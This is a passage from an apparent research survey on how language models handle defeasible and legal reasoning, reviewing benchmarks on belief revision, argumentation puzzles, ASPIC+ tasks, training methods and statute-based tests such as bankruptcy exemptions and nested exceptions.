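Sadhu and colleagues call this gap confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence that supports one's beliefs and resist evidence against them. A simpler explanation is that models tend to repeat their last answer. Repeating "yes" is correct after a supporting fact and wrong after a defeating one, so a model that ignored all new facts would have a gap of 100 points without favouring either kind of evidence.

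One could tell the two explanations apart by testing cases where a model has answered "no" and a new fact then reinstates the hypothesis, as the discovery that John took drugs reinstates his liability. A model with confirmation bias in favour of its own answer would tend to keep answering "no", while a model biased towards supporting the hypothesis would tend to switch to "yes". The five conditions that Sadhu and colleagues define don't include such cases.

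The gaps also come from somewhat different questions for each model, depending on what the model answered one step earlier. But this can hardly explain a result as extreme as that of GPT-5.1, which revised correctly in only 3.5 per cent of the relevant cases about default rules.

Some models that failed to revise their answer at first did so later in the conversation. In the default-rule conversations where the right answer changed, GPT-5 mini kept its first answer throughout in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5.1.

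When the order of the two questions was reversed, so that models had to label the effect of a defeating fact before answering whether the hypothesis held, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the label fell from 97 to 26 per cent. Qwen3-32B's fell from 80 to 41 per cent, and its gap grew from 67 to 82 points. Answering the main question first seems to help models identify what a fact does, even when they get that question wrong. A correct label therefore doesn't show that a model recognises the exception reliably, since the same model may not recognise it when the questions come in a different order.

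### Revising too much

The opposite failure is to withdraw a conclusion that has lost some of its support but still has enough. If John has two good excuses, incapacity and self-defence, and Tom's lawyer disproves the incapacity, John is still not liable. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026), Park, Lim and Choi tested for this failure in ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

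In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other versions, someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

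All the models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1 per cent accuracy when the answer should have changed but only 46.7 per cent when it should have stayed the same.

The 93.1 per cent figure may overstate the models' ability. Some models seem to have treated the withdrawal of B's priority as a reason to exclude B, and then compared only the other two candidates. This mistake gives the wrong answer only when B has the highest score. Park and colleagues found examples of it in the models' written reasoning.

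The models had similar problems on harder tests of logical inference. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary language, they got 63.1 per cent right before the withdrawal. Afterwards they got 30.9 per cent right when the answer should stay the same and 81.3 per cent right when it should change. On bAbI, which tests tracking of changing situations, they did slightly worse when the answer should change, so they didn't overreact on every test.

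Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged answers by only 3.2 points on average across four tasks, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Training on examples of the same task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks.

Models can also overreact to irrelevant information. When Sadhu and colleagues added a fact about a different branch of a family of categories, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer 36 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1 per cent of the time. In one of Kirkpatrick and Sterken's patterns, heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. The exception for A shouldn't affect B, just as one defendant's excuse doesn't help another, but the 28 models were right only 59 per cent of the time on average.

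GPT-5.1's good result on irrelevant facts should be interpreted alongside its failure to revise, because a model that rarely changes its answer will ignore irrelevant facts and exceptions alike. A model that drops its answer whenever something changes will do well on exceptions but badly on Park's questions where the answer should stay the same. A test needs both kinds of question to show that a model can tell an exception from an irrelevant fact.

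### Whether thinking step by step helps

Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Models that scored above 75 per cent when answering directly lost 11.14 points on average. Llama 2 70B lost 41.5 points and an early version of GPT-4 lost 12.6, but the first version of GPT-4o gained 17.4.

Researchers read the wrong answers of three models to find out why they were wrong. In some, the model treated a general rule as a claim about every case or required deductive proof. In others, it rejected a default because it might not hold often enough, or reasoned correctly but gave a final answer that contradicted its own steps.

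The 2026 results mostly suggest the opposite. Extended thinking cut Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 67 points to 1. In the task about candidates, asking for a brief reason before the answer raised accuracy from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent on cases where the answer should stay the same.

Better training may explain part of this, since Qwen3-32B's developers trained it to use extended thinking, whereas most of the older models were only following a request in the prompt. But Park and colleagues also used only a prompt, and some of their models date from 2024. The type of question probably matters too. A model asked whether one can "defeasibly infer" something may end up reasoning about what counts as an inference. Choosing a candidate by priority and score, by contrast, is a procedure that is easier to follow when the steps are written down.

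Extended thinking is no guarantee either. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, and it still failed to revise four times out of five.

### Proposing an exception

In all the tests described so far, the model is given the exception. *DeFAb* (2026) asks models to find one. The model gets a theory that makes a wrong prediction and has to propose a change that removes this prediction but keeps the unrelated ones. A judge faces a similar task when the existing rules would lead to an unacceptable result.

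In the June version, the best of four leading models scored 65 per cent. When only the worst of four ways of presenting the problems counted, the best score fell to 23.5 per cent, which suggested that models were responding to the wording more than to the logic. A rule-based solver got every problem right, taking under 50 microseconds on each.

In October, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) reported very different results in a rewritten version of *DeFAb*, using new tasks based on a database of gene functions. They gave six models 336 tasks, each presented in two styles. Most tasks asked for a missing fact or rule, and 36 asked for an exception.

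| Model | Solved in the direct style | Solved in the structured style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 273 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 205 | 99 |

The presentation still made a large difference to four of the models, but mostly for reasons unrelated to logic. Of their 1,054 failures, 652 broke the rules for submitting an answer and 366 ran into the length limit. Only 36 were properly submitted but wrong. Format errors may also explain part of the June drop. Because the tasks changed, the perfect scores don't show how much models improved between June and October.

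The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Cooper and colleagues found that simple symbolic repairs solve every task too. Suppose a theory predicts that all birds fly, and then a penguin doesn't. One could make an exception for that penguin, for all penguins or for all birds. An exception for all birds fails the test because it destroys good predictions about sparrows. But an exception for the one penguin passes, even though the theory will be wrong about the next one. The legal equivalent would be excusing John by name instead of excusing people who lack capacity. Cooper and colleagues are developing a version in which the exception must also cover other relevant cases.

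### Models these tests leave out

These papers do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models at the end of 2026. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models they cover are GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Cooper and colleagues tested only on repairing theories.

The evidence on the other failures comes from older or smaller models. Sadhu and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.1 and no model from Anthropic or the Gemini family. The models in Park and colleagues' study have at most 32 billion parameters. The results show that a model can apply explicit rules well and still revise its conclusions poorly, but the error rates could be much lower in the leading models. Sadhu and colleagues' program can generate new conversations at any level of difficulty, so anyone with access to the leading models could test this without writing new questions.

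## Can models work out which arguments stand, and learn to

In the fourth row of John's case, G defeats C, C defeats B and B defeats A, so reaching the verdict requires following a chain of four arguments. The tests in the previous section mostly involved one exception at a time. Other researchers have given language models whole networks of arguments to evaluate, and some have trained models to do it. A model that gets the answer right may have followed the arguments or found a shortcut that works only for puzzles of that kind.

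### Witnesses who accuse each other of lying

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, tested seven models on puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. One puzzle has four witnesses:

- Alice says that the train is late.
- Bob says that Alice is lying.
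- Charlie says that Alice is lying.
- Dan says that Charlie is lying.

The model must decide whether to believe that the train is late. Each statement is an argument, and each accusation defeats the argument of the witness it accuses. Nobody accuses Bob or Dan, so their arguments stand, and F(∅) = {Bob, Dan}. Dan defeats Charlie, which removes one of the two accusations against Alice, but nobody defeats Bob, who made the other. Applying F again gives F({Bob, Dan}) = {Bob, Dan}, so the calculation ends without Alice and the answer is no.

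A program produced thousands of these puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements, so a model was unlikely to have seen one before. In the simplest puzzles, up to 25 witnesses form a chain in which each accuses the one before. The branching puzzles have up to 15 witnesses, and several separate chains can lead to the first witness, as they do to Alice. A third set presents the statements of the branching puzzles in random order.

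The models were those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered in January 2025. Six of them got between 54 and 77 per cent of the chains right, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The table shows the results for the two best models, split by correct answer. The figures for "no" follow from the published totals.

| Puzzles | GPT-4o, answer "yes" | GPT-4o, answer "no" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer "yes" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer "no" |
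|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 1 to 25 witnesses | 92% | 51% | 92% | 61% |
| Branching, first witness first | 95% | 48% | 79% | 88% |
| Branching, random order | 76% | 75% | 35% | 95% |

GPT-4o was biased toward "yes". On chains of up to 50 witnesses, its overall accuracy fell to 63 per cent, mainly because it missed even more of the cases where the answer was "no". The smaller GPT-4o-mini often failed with just two witnesses. When Bob accused Alice, it replied that one should believe Alice because nothing supported Bob's accusation, though the puzzle's rule doesn't require support. GPT-4o almost always solved chains of two, but it made the same mistake in longer chains with an even number of witnesses.

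The order of the statements also affected the answer. On the four-witness puzzle, GPT-4o worked down from Alice to Dan and concluded that Dan was truthful, so Charlie was lying and the train was late. It had mentioned Bob but left him out of the conclusion. When the same puzzle began with Dan, followed by Charlie, Bob and Alice, GPT-4o answered correctly. It still worked from top to bottom, but now it started with a witness nobody accuses, which is also where the calculation of the grounded extension starts.

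Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tends to treat the first statement it is given as true. Both models in the table answered "yes" less often when the order was random, which fits this explanation. Random order improved the results for GPT-4o, which had been answering "yes" far too often, but worsened them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which now missed about two thirds of the correct "yes" answers.

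Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because only 9 per cent of the branching puzzles have the answer "yes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 87 to 90 per cent when the order was random, but a model that always answered "no" would have scored 91 per cent.

The seventh model was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved all 75 chains it received, three for each length. It also received 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and solved 91.6 per cent of them. All 22 of its mistakes were "yes" answers. The published scores imply that only 12 of the 262 answers should have been "yes", so always answering "no" would have scored 95.4 per cent. Still, GPT-4o had got 236 of these puzzles wrong, so o1-preview was much better at them.

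### When counting is enough

In a chain where each witness accuses the one before, nobody accuses the last witness, so that witness stands, the one before falls, the one before that stands, and so on. One should therefore believe the first witness exactly when the number of witnesses is odd. Steging and colleagues found that o1-preview sometimes identified this pattern and used it to justify its answer.

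I wouldn't call this cheating, since the pattern follows from the definitions and a person solving 25 of these puzzles would probably notice it too. The pattern also holds for the branching puzzles, where one should believe the first witness exactly when every chain of accusers has an even number of witnesses. In the four-witness puzzle, Bob forms a chain of one, which is odd, so the answer is no.

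But a model could also just count the witnesses. An even total always means "no" in these puzzles, so this method gets the four-witness puzzle right without considering who accused whom. It fails if a fifth witness, Erin, accuses Dan. The total is then odd, but the answer is still "no" because nobody has accused Bob.

Neither way of counting works for every set of arguments. John's case is a chain of four, so counting gives the correct verdict, "not liable". If D4 did not rank above D3, C and G would defeat each other, and all four arguments would be undecided. A model that had learned only to count would still answer "not liable". The witness puzzles can't reveal this mistake because they contain no loops or priorities.

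Counting is itself hard for a model that has to answer immediately. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) analyses a closely related problem, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The paper gives an upper bound on the expected error of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. This bound grows exponentially with the length of the string when the transformer answers in a single pass, but only linearly when it writes out intermediate steps.

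The result suggests why a model that reasons at length could do so well on chains, although an upper bound doesn't show how large the error is. The result doesn't explain GPT-4o's failures, because GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning, but its steps were wrong or left out a witness.

### Twelve tasks with an exact checker

ArgGYM, a test that Deveci and colleagues published in September 2026, includes the loops and priorities that the witness puzzles lack. Its problems are small ASPIC+ theories with premises, strict and defeasible rules, and rankings. Almost all of them use meaningless labels such as "ko9", so knowing about the world doesn't help. Six tasks require the model to analyse a theory:

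- translate a description in English into formal rules
- list, in a workable order, the premises and rules that support a claim
- find every point where the support for a failed claim breaks down, and what defeats it
- label claims as justified, overruled or undecided
- decide whether claims are acceptable under other kinds of extension
- predict which labels change after an update.

In the other six, the model has to change the theory:

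- add priorities that produce a requested set of labels
- make the opposite of a justified claim justified, without adding strict rules
- do the same with strict rules allowed
- overturn a justified claim
- rescue a claim under attack
- overturn one claim and rescue another at the same time.

A solver checks the answers. Construction tasks have no stored solution, so the solver adds the model's rules to the theory, recalculates which arguments stand and checks whether the requested result holds. An answer fails if it uses more than twice the smallest number of additions that the problem's generator found. Deveci and colleagues also checked the solver against a separately written one, and both gave the same status for every claim in 11,400 calculations.

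The test has 1,440 problems, spread evenly across the tasks, fifteen levels of structure and four ways of comparing arguments. Deveci and colleagues ran it on 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. They did not test any Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so some current models may score higher than the best result below. The table shows the share of problems that some of the tested models got completely right, each at its best reasoning setting.

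| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Last link | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% | 92.9% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% | 50.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
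| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Many of the wrong answers were mostly right. When Qwen3.5 27B labelled claims, it scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got every label right in only 35.8 per cent of problems. Between the simplest five levels and the last five, the share of these problems it got completely right fell from 72.5 to 10 per cent, while its partial score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a partial score of 93.6 on the diagnosis problems, found every point of failure in only 57.5 per cent of them.

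Strict scoring will always produce some gap like this. If a model labels each of ten claims correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only 35 per cent of the time. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where models got any whole problems right, they did so more often than this kind of calculation predicts, so their errors must cluster in particular problems. Formatting was rarely to blame. In a sample of 11,671 failed analyses, 82.6 per cent contained a wrong judgment and only six were correct answers in the wrong layout.

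Errors were more common after long derivations, and also for claims whose correct label was "undecided", in 16 of the 20 model settings that Deveci and colleagues examined. This fits models that can follow a chain of defeats to its end but handle deadlocks badly, though other explanations are possible. The higher levels seem to be harder because of structural features like the length of derivations and the number of attackers. After Deveci and colleagues accounted for these, the level itself had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks.

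All the models in the table that solved anything did better under the last-link principle. This may be encouraging for legal uses, since Sartor uses that principle for law, but the last-link and weakest-link problems are different theories, and Deveci and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't show the effect of changing only the principle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better under weakest link on two of the analysis tasks, including diagnosis, where it scored 73.3 per cent against 28.3 per cent under last link.

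Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did the labelling task on the same theories under both principles, which allows a fairer comparison. On 60 theories written for weakest link, it scored 16.7 per cent under that principle and 26.7 per cent under last link. On 60 written for last link, it scored 23.3 per cent under that principle and 20.0 per cent under weakest link, a difference that could easily be chance. So the principle probably matters, but less than the table suggests.

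Allowing models to add strict rules sometimes made them perform worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash established the opposite of a claim in 86.7 per cent of problems when it could not add strict rules, but in only 60 per cent when it could. Strict rules allow a shorter solution, but the limit on additions then shrinks too, so an answer that passed before may now be too long. Some smaller models improved with the same change, including Qwen3.5 9B, which rose from 20.8 to 44.2 per cent.

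### Teaching the steps

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, trained two small models on 60,000 argument graphs with 6 to 25 arguments each. The graphs were random and could contain loops, so a model couldn't solve them by counting. The training examples included the answer and the steps that lead to it:

1. Label every argument without an attacker IN.
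2. Label every argument that an IN argument attacks OUT.
3. Label an argument IN if all its attackers are OUT.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and label the rest UNDECIDED.

The IN arguments form the grounded extension, which is the smallest complete extension. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The models also learned to find the complete extensions when the question included the grounded extension.

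| Model | Grounded extension right | Complete extensions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with step-by-step instructions | 54% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 31% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 97% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 95% | 85% |

A score of 97 per cent doesn't show that the model learned the procedure, because the test graphs were the same sizes as the training graphs. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models on the answers alone. These models did almost as well on graphs with up to 25 arguments. Neither group had seen graphs with 26 to 35 arguments in training. On those, the accuracy of the answer-only models dropped sharply, to about 30 per cent at some sizes, while the accuracy of the models trained on the steps declined gradually.

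Part of that advantage might come from writing more before answering, whatever the text contains. To test this, Li and colleagues trained additional models on examples that gave the result of each step but not the reason for it. For the fourth row of John's case, such an example might state that C is OUT without mentioning that G attacks it. The table shows average accuracy for the grounded extension on the larger graphs.

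| Content of the training examples | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68% | 58% |
| Results of the steps, and the answer | 72% | 66% |
| Steps with reasons, and the answer | 85% | 80% |

This is good evidence that the models trained with reasons learned something close to the procedure, and that those trained on answers relied more on patterns that hold for graphs of familiar sizes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the examples with reasons were also longer. And 85 per cent is far below a solver's accuracy, since a correct program for these steps doesn't get less accurate as the graph grows.

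The language models typically made mistakes in carrying out the steps. They cited attacks that did not exist, misread labels they had already assigned, stopped too early, or labelled an argument IN before all its attackers were OUT. When an earlier neural network built specially for graphs was wrong, it usually answered that no argument stood, even if the right answer was easy to find. The language models write out their steps, so a reader can find the one that went wrong.

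### Turning a check into a reward

Li and colleagues showed their models how to reach the answer. Deveci and colleagues instead let Qwen3.5-4B find its own way and rewarded it for right answers, a method called reinforcement learning. It works like this:

1. A program generates a new problem, and the solver confirms that it has the intended structure.
2. The model writes several answers.
3. The solver checks each one. A completely correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, except that partly correct answers earn some credit on four of the analysis tasks.
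4. The training program adjusts the model so that answers that earned more than the others become more likely.

The training favoured types of problem that the model was solving about half the time at that point, because the model can't learn from comparing answers that are all correct or all wrong.

After 200 rounds of training, the model took a new set of 1,440 problems.

| Problems | Before training | After training |
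|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Construction tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Combinations of task and level left out of training, levels 1–12 | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Levels 13–15, above any in training | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The last two rows show that the model didn't just memorise the kinds of problem it had practised. But there was only one training run, and Deveci and colleagues chose some of the training combinations because the model already had partial success on them, which makes the comparison with the combinations left out of training less reliable.

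The model became much better at changing theories than at analysing them, which is odd because changing a theory would seem to require understanding it. The reason may be that many different changes work, so the model needs only one reliable method, whereas an analysis has to get every detail right.

Undercutting attacks would make a good recipe, because they succeed regardless of priorities. Suppose the task is to establish that John is not liable in the third row of his case, where C has removed his excuse. One new rule is enough:

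IncapableByFault(x) ⇒ ¬D3(x)

This undercuts C, so B stands again and John is not liable. It is absurd as law, because it disables D3 in exactly the cases D3 is meant to cover. A solver would still accept it, because the solver checks only whether the requested result follows. If the trained model relies on this recipe, its construction scores should fall sharply on problems that forbid new undercutting attacks. They should fall much less if the model has learned to work out which arguments stand.

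The model never learned to solve one type of construction problem, in which it had to add priorities under the weakest-link principle and every solution required ranking one premise above another. Only 1 of 2,480 training attempts earned a reward, and the model solved none of these problems in the evaluations before or after training. A method that learns from successful attempts has almost none to learn from here, but worked examples like those of Li and colleagues might help.

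### Results on other tests

The trained model improved on only some of the tests that other researchers wrote, which suggests that the training did not teach it to reason defeasibly in general. LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval test several kinds of logical reasoning in ordinary language.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| LogicNMR | 94.1% | 95.5% |
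| δ-NLI | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Belief-R | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| LogicBench | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Multi-LogiEval | 75.6% | 74.8% |

Only the changes in the first three rows are larger than chance would explain. BoardgameQA and LogicNMR are the tests most like ArgGYM, but their scores had little room to rise. The gain was still 4.4 points on the BoardgameQA questions with the longest chains of reasoning. Scores on δ-NLI improved partly because the scoring program could read the model's answers more easily. On Belief-R, the model still almost never withdrew a conclusion.

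The model's average on LogicBench did not change, but its score on the 440 yes-or-no questions about nonmonotonic reasoning fell by 2 points. It lost 6.3 points on questions about priorities and 6.7 on one type of question about exceptions, both subjects it had practised. The questions may follow different conventions from ASPIC+, in which case the model could have learned one system's rules at the expense of another's. The same problem would arise when a lawyer asks about an exception in ordinary language, because the question doesn't specify which system to use.

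The model kept its general abilities. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, and it gained about 5 points on both GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Much of this gain came from the model finishing within the length limit more often. On the science questions it completed both before and after training, it gained only 1.9 points, which could be chance.

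## How models handle statutes and precedents

In 1993, Bench-Capon tested whether a neural network could learn the law from decided cases alone. According to Verheij's commentary on the experiment, the cases were artificial and concerned a benefit for older people who visit a spouse in hospital. The networks decided these cases accurately but missed some of the legal conditions. A language model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and when its verdict is wrong, the mistake may be unrelated to exceptions.

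### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) sets out the six conditions for Bench-Capon's benefit:

1. The applicant is a woman of at least 60 or a man of at least 65.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of five contributions.
3. The patient is the applicant's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the country.
5. The applicant's resources are below 3,000.
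6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 for an out-patient.

A network can ignore some of these conditions and still do well. Suppose half of all applicants meet each of the six conditions, independently of the others. A network that ignores two conditions is wrong only when an applicant meets the other four but fails at least one of the two it ignores. The chance of this is (1/2)⁴ × 3/4, so the network is right about 95 per cent of the time.

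Steging and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with modern networks and much more data, and the problem remained. Accuracy on ordinary cases can't reveal it, so *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* adds tests that each target one part of the law. For example, a test of the age condition could use applicants who meet the other five conditions, so that only age and sex affect the outcome.

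Language models can find shortcuts too. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from a multiple-choice law test, leaving only the four possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent with the questions included and 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they restored the questions but replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options is correct", its score fell to 52 per cent. The questions come from MMLU, a widely used public test, so the model may have seen them in training. The wording of the options may also hint at which one is right. In either case, the 87 per cent score overstates how much law the model applied.

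Wrong answers also have several possible causes. In the fourth row of John's case, where he is not liable, a model could hold him liable because:

- it overlooked the medical report about his addiction
- it used an old version of the code, without D4
- it decided that two years of drug use was too short to be a "chronic condition"
- it had the right facts and rules but failed to work out that D4 restores the excuse that D3 removed.

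Only the last of these is an error of inference. The others are errors in reading the facts, finding the law and interpreting a vague term. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, treat these tasks as separate demands on any system that assists judges. They also require the system to apply the burden of proof, because one that decides on weak evidence without doing so skips an essential part of a fair trial.

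### Bankruptcy exemptions

A test can isolate inference by supplying all the relevant law and leaving out vague terms. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) does this with American bankruptcy law. Lawsky is the tax scholar who proposed default logic for statutes.

People who file for bankruptcy can protect some of their property from creditors, for example up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. Each state has its own list of exemptions. A debtor may choose the federal list instead, unless the state forbids it. A solver computed the answers to 9,765 problems using an encoding of the federal list and those of five states. The encoding omits exemptions that depend on terms such as "reasonably necessary".

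The problems cover five tasks, each building on the ones before. The table shows the best score among 13 models. Scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missing and extra answers.

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find which lists of exemptions the debtor may use | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Match each item of property to exemptions | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Calculate how much each exemption protects | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
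| Calculate the smallest total left unprotected | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Give the best complete plan | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The harder levels have more property, more former homes and more states. Former homes matter because the debtor's residence before filing determines which state's law applies. The reasoning models were almost perfect with one home and only slightly worse with two. Their scores then fell more sharply, dropping most, by at least 0.145, between three homes and four.

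More property makes planning harder. If a car is worth $6,000, a general exemption might cover the $1,550 that the vehicle exemption doesn't, but that leaves less of the general exemption for other items. Going from two to eight items lowered Llama 4 Scout's score for the complete plan by 0.348. GPT-5's score fell by only 0.034, so the number of items alone can't explain its low scores at the advanced level.

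Servantez and colleagues also added opinions with no legal force and irrelevant facts, such as a 28-day stay in another state for a boating course. These additions had little effect on how well the strongest models, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did on the first four tasks, but substantially lowered their scores on the complete plan. The models could evidently recognise the additions as irrelevant, but did so less reliably when the problem was harder.

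Giving a model the correct answers to earlier steps usually helped, which means many final errors had carried over from those steps. But four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the unprotected total when they received the correct exemptions or their values. Servantez and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded these models for working through whole problems rather than continuing someone else's partial solution.

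Much of this difficulty comes from arithmetic and planning. The task closest to John's case is finding the available lists, because a state's ban on the federal list is an exception to the debtor's right to choose. Even on that task, no model scored above 0.63 at the advanced level, though the dates probably caused many of the errors.

### Nested "unless" clauses

*Confidently Wrong*, from July 2026, tests exceptions more directly. Its authors are from Aethis, a company that sells a rule engine, and they compare that engine with language models. Their 225 scenarios cover two requirements for British citizenship, an invented insurance policy and an invented law on spacecraft crews. The crew law includes these rules:

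- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement.
- On orbital missions, the age exemption does not apply.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt on any mission.

A person therefore satisfies this part of the law if the following is true:

(500 hours ∧ Licence) ∨ (Aged 60 ∧ ¬Orbital) ∨ 1,000 hours

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. All seven mistakes were wrong refusals. Ten more runs of each failed scenario produced no correct answers, so taking a majority vote would not have helped.

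The paper calls the main problem "exception chain collapse", but some of the failures occur in cases that don't require following a chain of exceptions. Opus 4.6 repeatedly refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies on experience alone. It also refused a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours who was going on an orbital mission, although this person meets the basic requirement and needs no exemption. In both cases the model seems to have focused on a way of qualifying that the person didn't satisfy and overlooked one that they did. The paper calls this mistake "exemption anchoring".

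A later prompt included an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently and a warning about chains of exceptions. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, including people with 499 hours. Its score fell to 44 out of 68. Another prompt might work better, but this result shows that warning a model about missed exceptions can make it find exceptions that don't apply.

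These error rates are probably higher than for ordinary applications, because the authors added 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. The leading models they tested made no mistakes on the simpler citizenship rules. The engine's perfect score on all 225 scenarios is also weak evidence in its favour, since the answer key consists of the same formal rules that the engine runs.

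### The same name, different results

The authors repeated some of the tests in April 2026, using the same model names. Most of Opus 4.6's failures had disappeared.

| Model and scenarios | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, spacecraft | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, including 16 new ones |
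| GPT-5.3, hardest insurance scenarios | 7 of 11 | Model no longer available |

The developers had not announced a new version of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even an improvement would cause problems for an office that used one of these models to decide applications. Two identical applicants could get different answers a month apart although the law had not changed, and any test the office ran before adopting the model would be out of date.

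The cause of the change is less certain. According to the authors, the prompt and testing software were the same in both months. But they had already corrected GPT-5.3's score from 3 to 7 out of 11 after finding that their software had cut off some of its answers. They also withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4 that they couldn't reproduce. Chance probably doesn't explain the change in Opus 4.6, which had failed the same seven scenarios every time, but it could easily explain Sonnet 4.6's two extra mistakes.

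Because the best models now had almost perfect scores, a further test used 20 new, harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, without extended reasoning, and all 20 when set to reason first. Opus 4.7 got 18. These results predate the leading public models at the end of 2026, so the error rates may be out of date.

### Old law, new law and false law

All the tests above give the model the rules. In practice, somebody first has to determine which rules were in force. If John smashed the car before D4 became law but was tried afterwards, the verdict may depend on whether the court applies the law from the date of the act or the date of the trial. A model that picks the wrong version can reach the wrong verdict even if it reasons correctly from that version.

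*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests this with 100 questions based on Korean judgments. Each describes a judgment and a change in the law, and the model has to choose which combination of act and trial dates would lead to the same result. With four options, guessing gives 25 per cent. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Older law applies | Newer law applies |
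|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 5% | 60% |
| Low | 43% | 75% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% |
| High | 49% | 77% |

At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 did far worse than guessing when the older law applied, so it was probably applying the newer law by default. More reasoning corrected much of this, but only up to a point. Gemini 3 Flash did better at low effort, with 72 per cent accuracy when the older law applied and 82 per cent when the newer one did.

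In a second task, the model must decide whether a set of provisions is enough to answer a client's question and, if not, which other provision is needed. This resembles Holton's "That's it" premise, because anyone who relies on a rule assumes that nothing else in the law changes the result. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time when the provisions were sufficient, but only 65 per cent when some were missing. At minimal effort it was right in 72 per cent of the cases with missing provisions, so more reasoning made it worse at these. Jung and colleagues suspect that the model filled the gap from memory instead of identifying it. The 279 questions come from just 22 consultations, so a few unusual consultations could have a large effect on the results.

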